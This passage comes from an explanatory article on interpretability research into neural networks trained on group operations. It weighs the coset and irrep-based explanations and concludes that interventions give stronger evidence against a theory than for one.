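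Exact cosets reappear in groups that have suitable subgroups. In *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, McCracken, Wei and colleagues studied networks trained on the rotations and reflections of regular polygons and found that pre-activations concentrate on exact or approximate cosets. *Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, reports the same for perceptrons and transformers. In *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure*, McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues (2026) studied groups whose elements are lists of numbers added entry by entry modulo a prime, and found that neurons respond only to coset structures.

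Cosets are therefore not peculiar to S5 and S6. However, Gavin McCracken is first author of three of these papers, so they are not independent confirmations. The papers also don't settle the dispute over permutations, because the ρ-set account predicts neurons that respond to cosets too.

### What the authors conclude about interpretability

Stander and three co-authors mainly advise researchers to treat a proposed mechanism as a theory until it has been tested thoroughly. They consider finding a circuit in a larger model only a first step, because it shows that activity in part of the network correlates with a task on a certain set of examples, and more than one theory can fit that result.

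Stander and coauthors use their own project as an example. Their early observation that neurons concentrate on particular irreps, which is also the starting point for GCR, was correct but did not reveal the mechanism. They became confident in the coset theory only after altering the network and seeing it respond as they expected.

Wu and colleagues' results suggest that this standard is still too low. They repeated the interventions on networks that had learned to add modulo 53, which cannot use the coset mechanism because 53 is prime. The effects were in the same direction. Flipping the sign of the left values cut accuracy from 99.6 per cent to zero, while flipping both signs did no harm. Upward noise reduced accuracy to 49.8 per cent and downward noise only to 83.2 per cent. Taking the absolute value lowered the loss from 0.071 to 0.0045.

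An intervention can therefore fit several theories, just as an observation can. Wu and colleagues conclude that interventions can give strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for it. To decide between two explanations, researchers need an experiment where the explanations predict different results. Most of the 2024 interventions tested the coset theory's predictions without establishing what GCR would predict.

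Stander and colleagues hope that similar methods will eventually help people test, audit and monitor networks in real use. They also warn that trusting methods that only seem to work "could be disastrous". Their permutation study does not demonstrate such harm, and they say its setting is too small to be directly relevant to real-world uses.

The warning applies to larger models better than the mechanism does. Two careful teams reached different conclusions even though they had a small network, every possible input and a well-developed mathematical theory of the task. People who study language models have few of these advantages, so their mistakes are likely to be harder to notice. But the dispute doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. Irreps and cosets are so closely related that many measurements fit both, and other tasks may not have two descriptions that are so easy to confuse.
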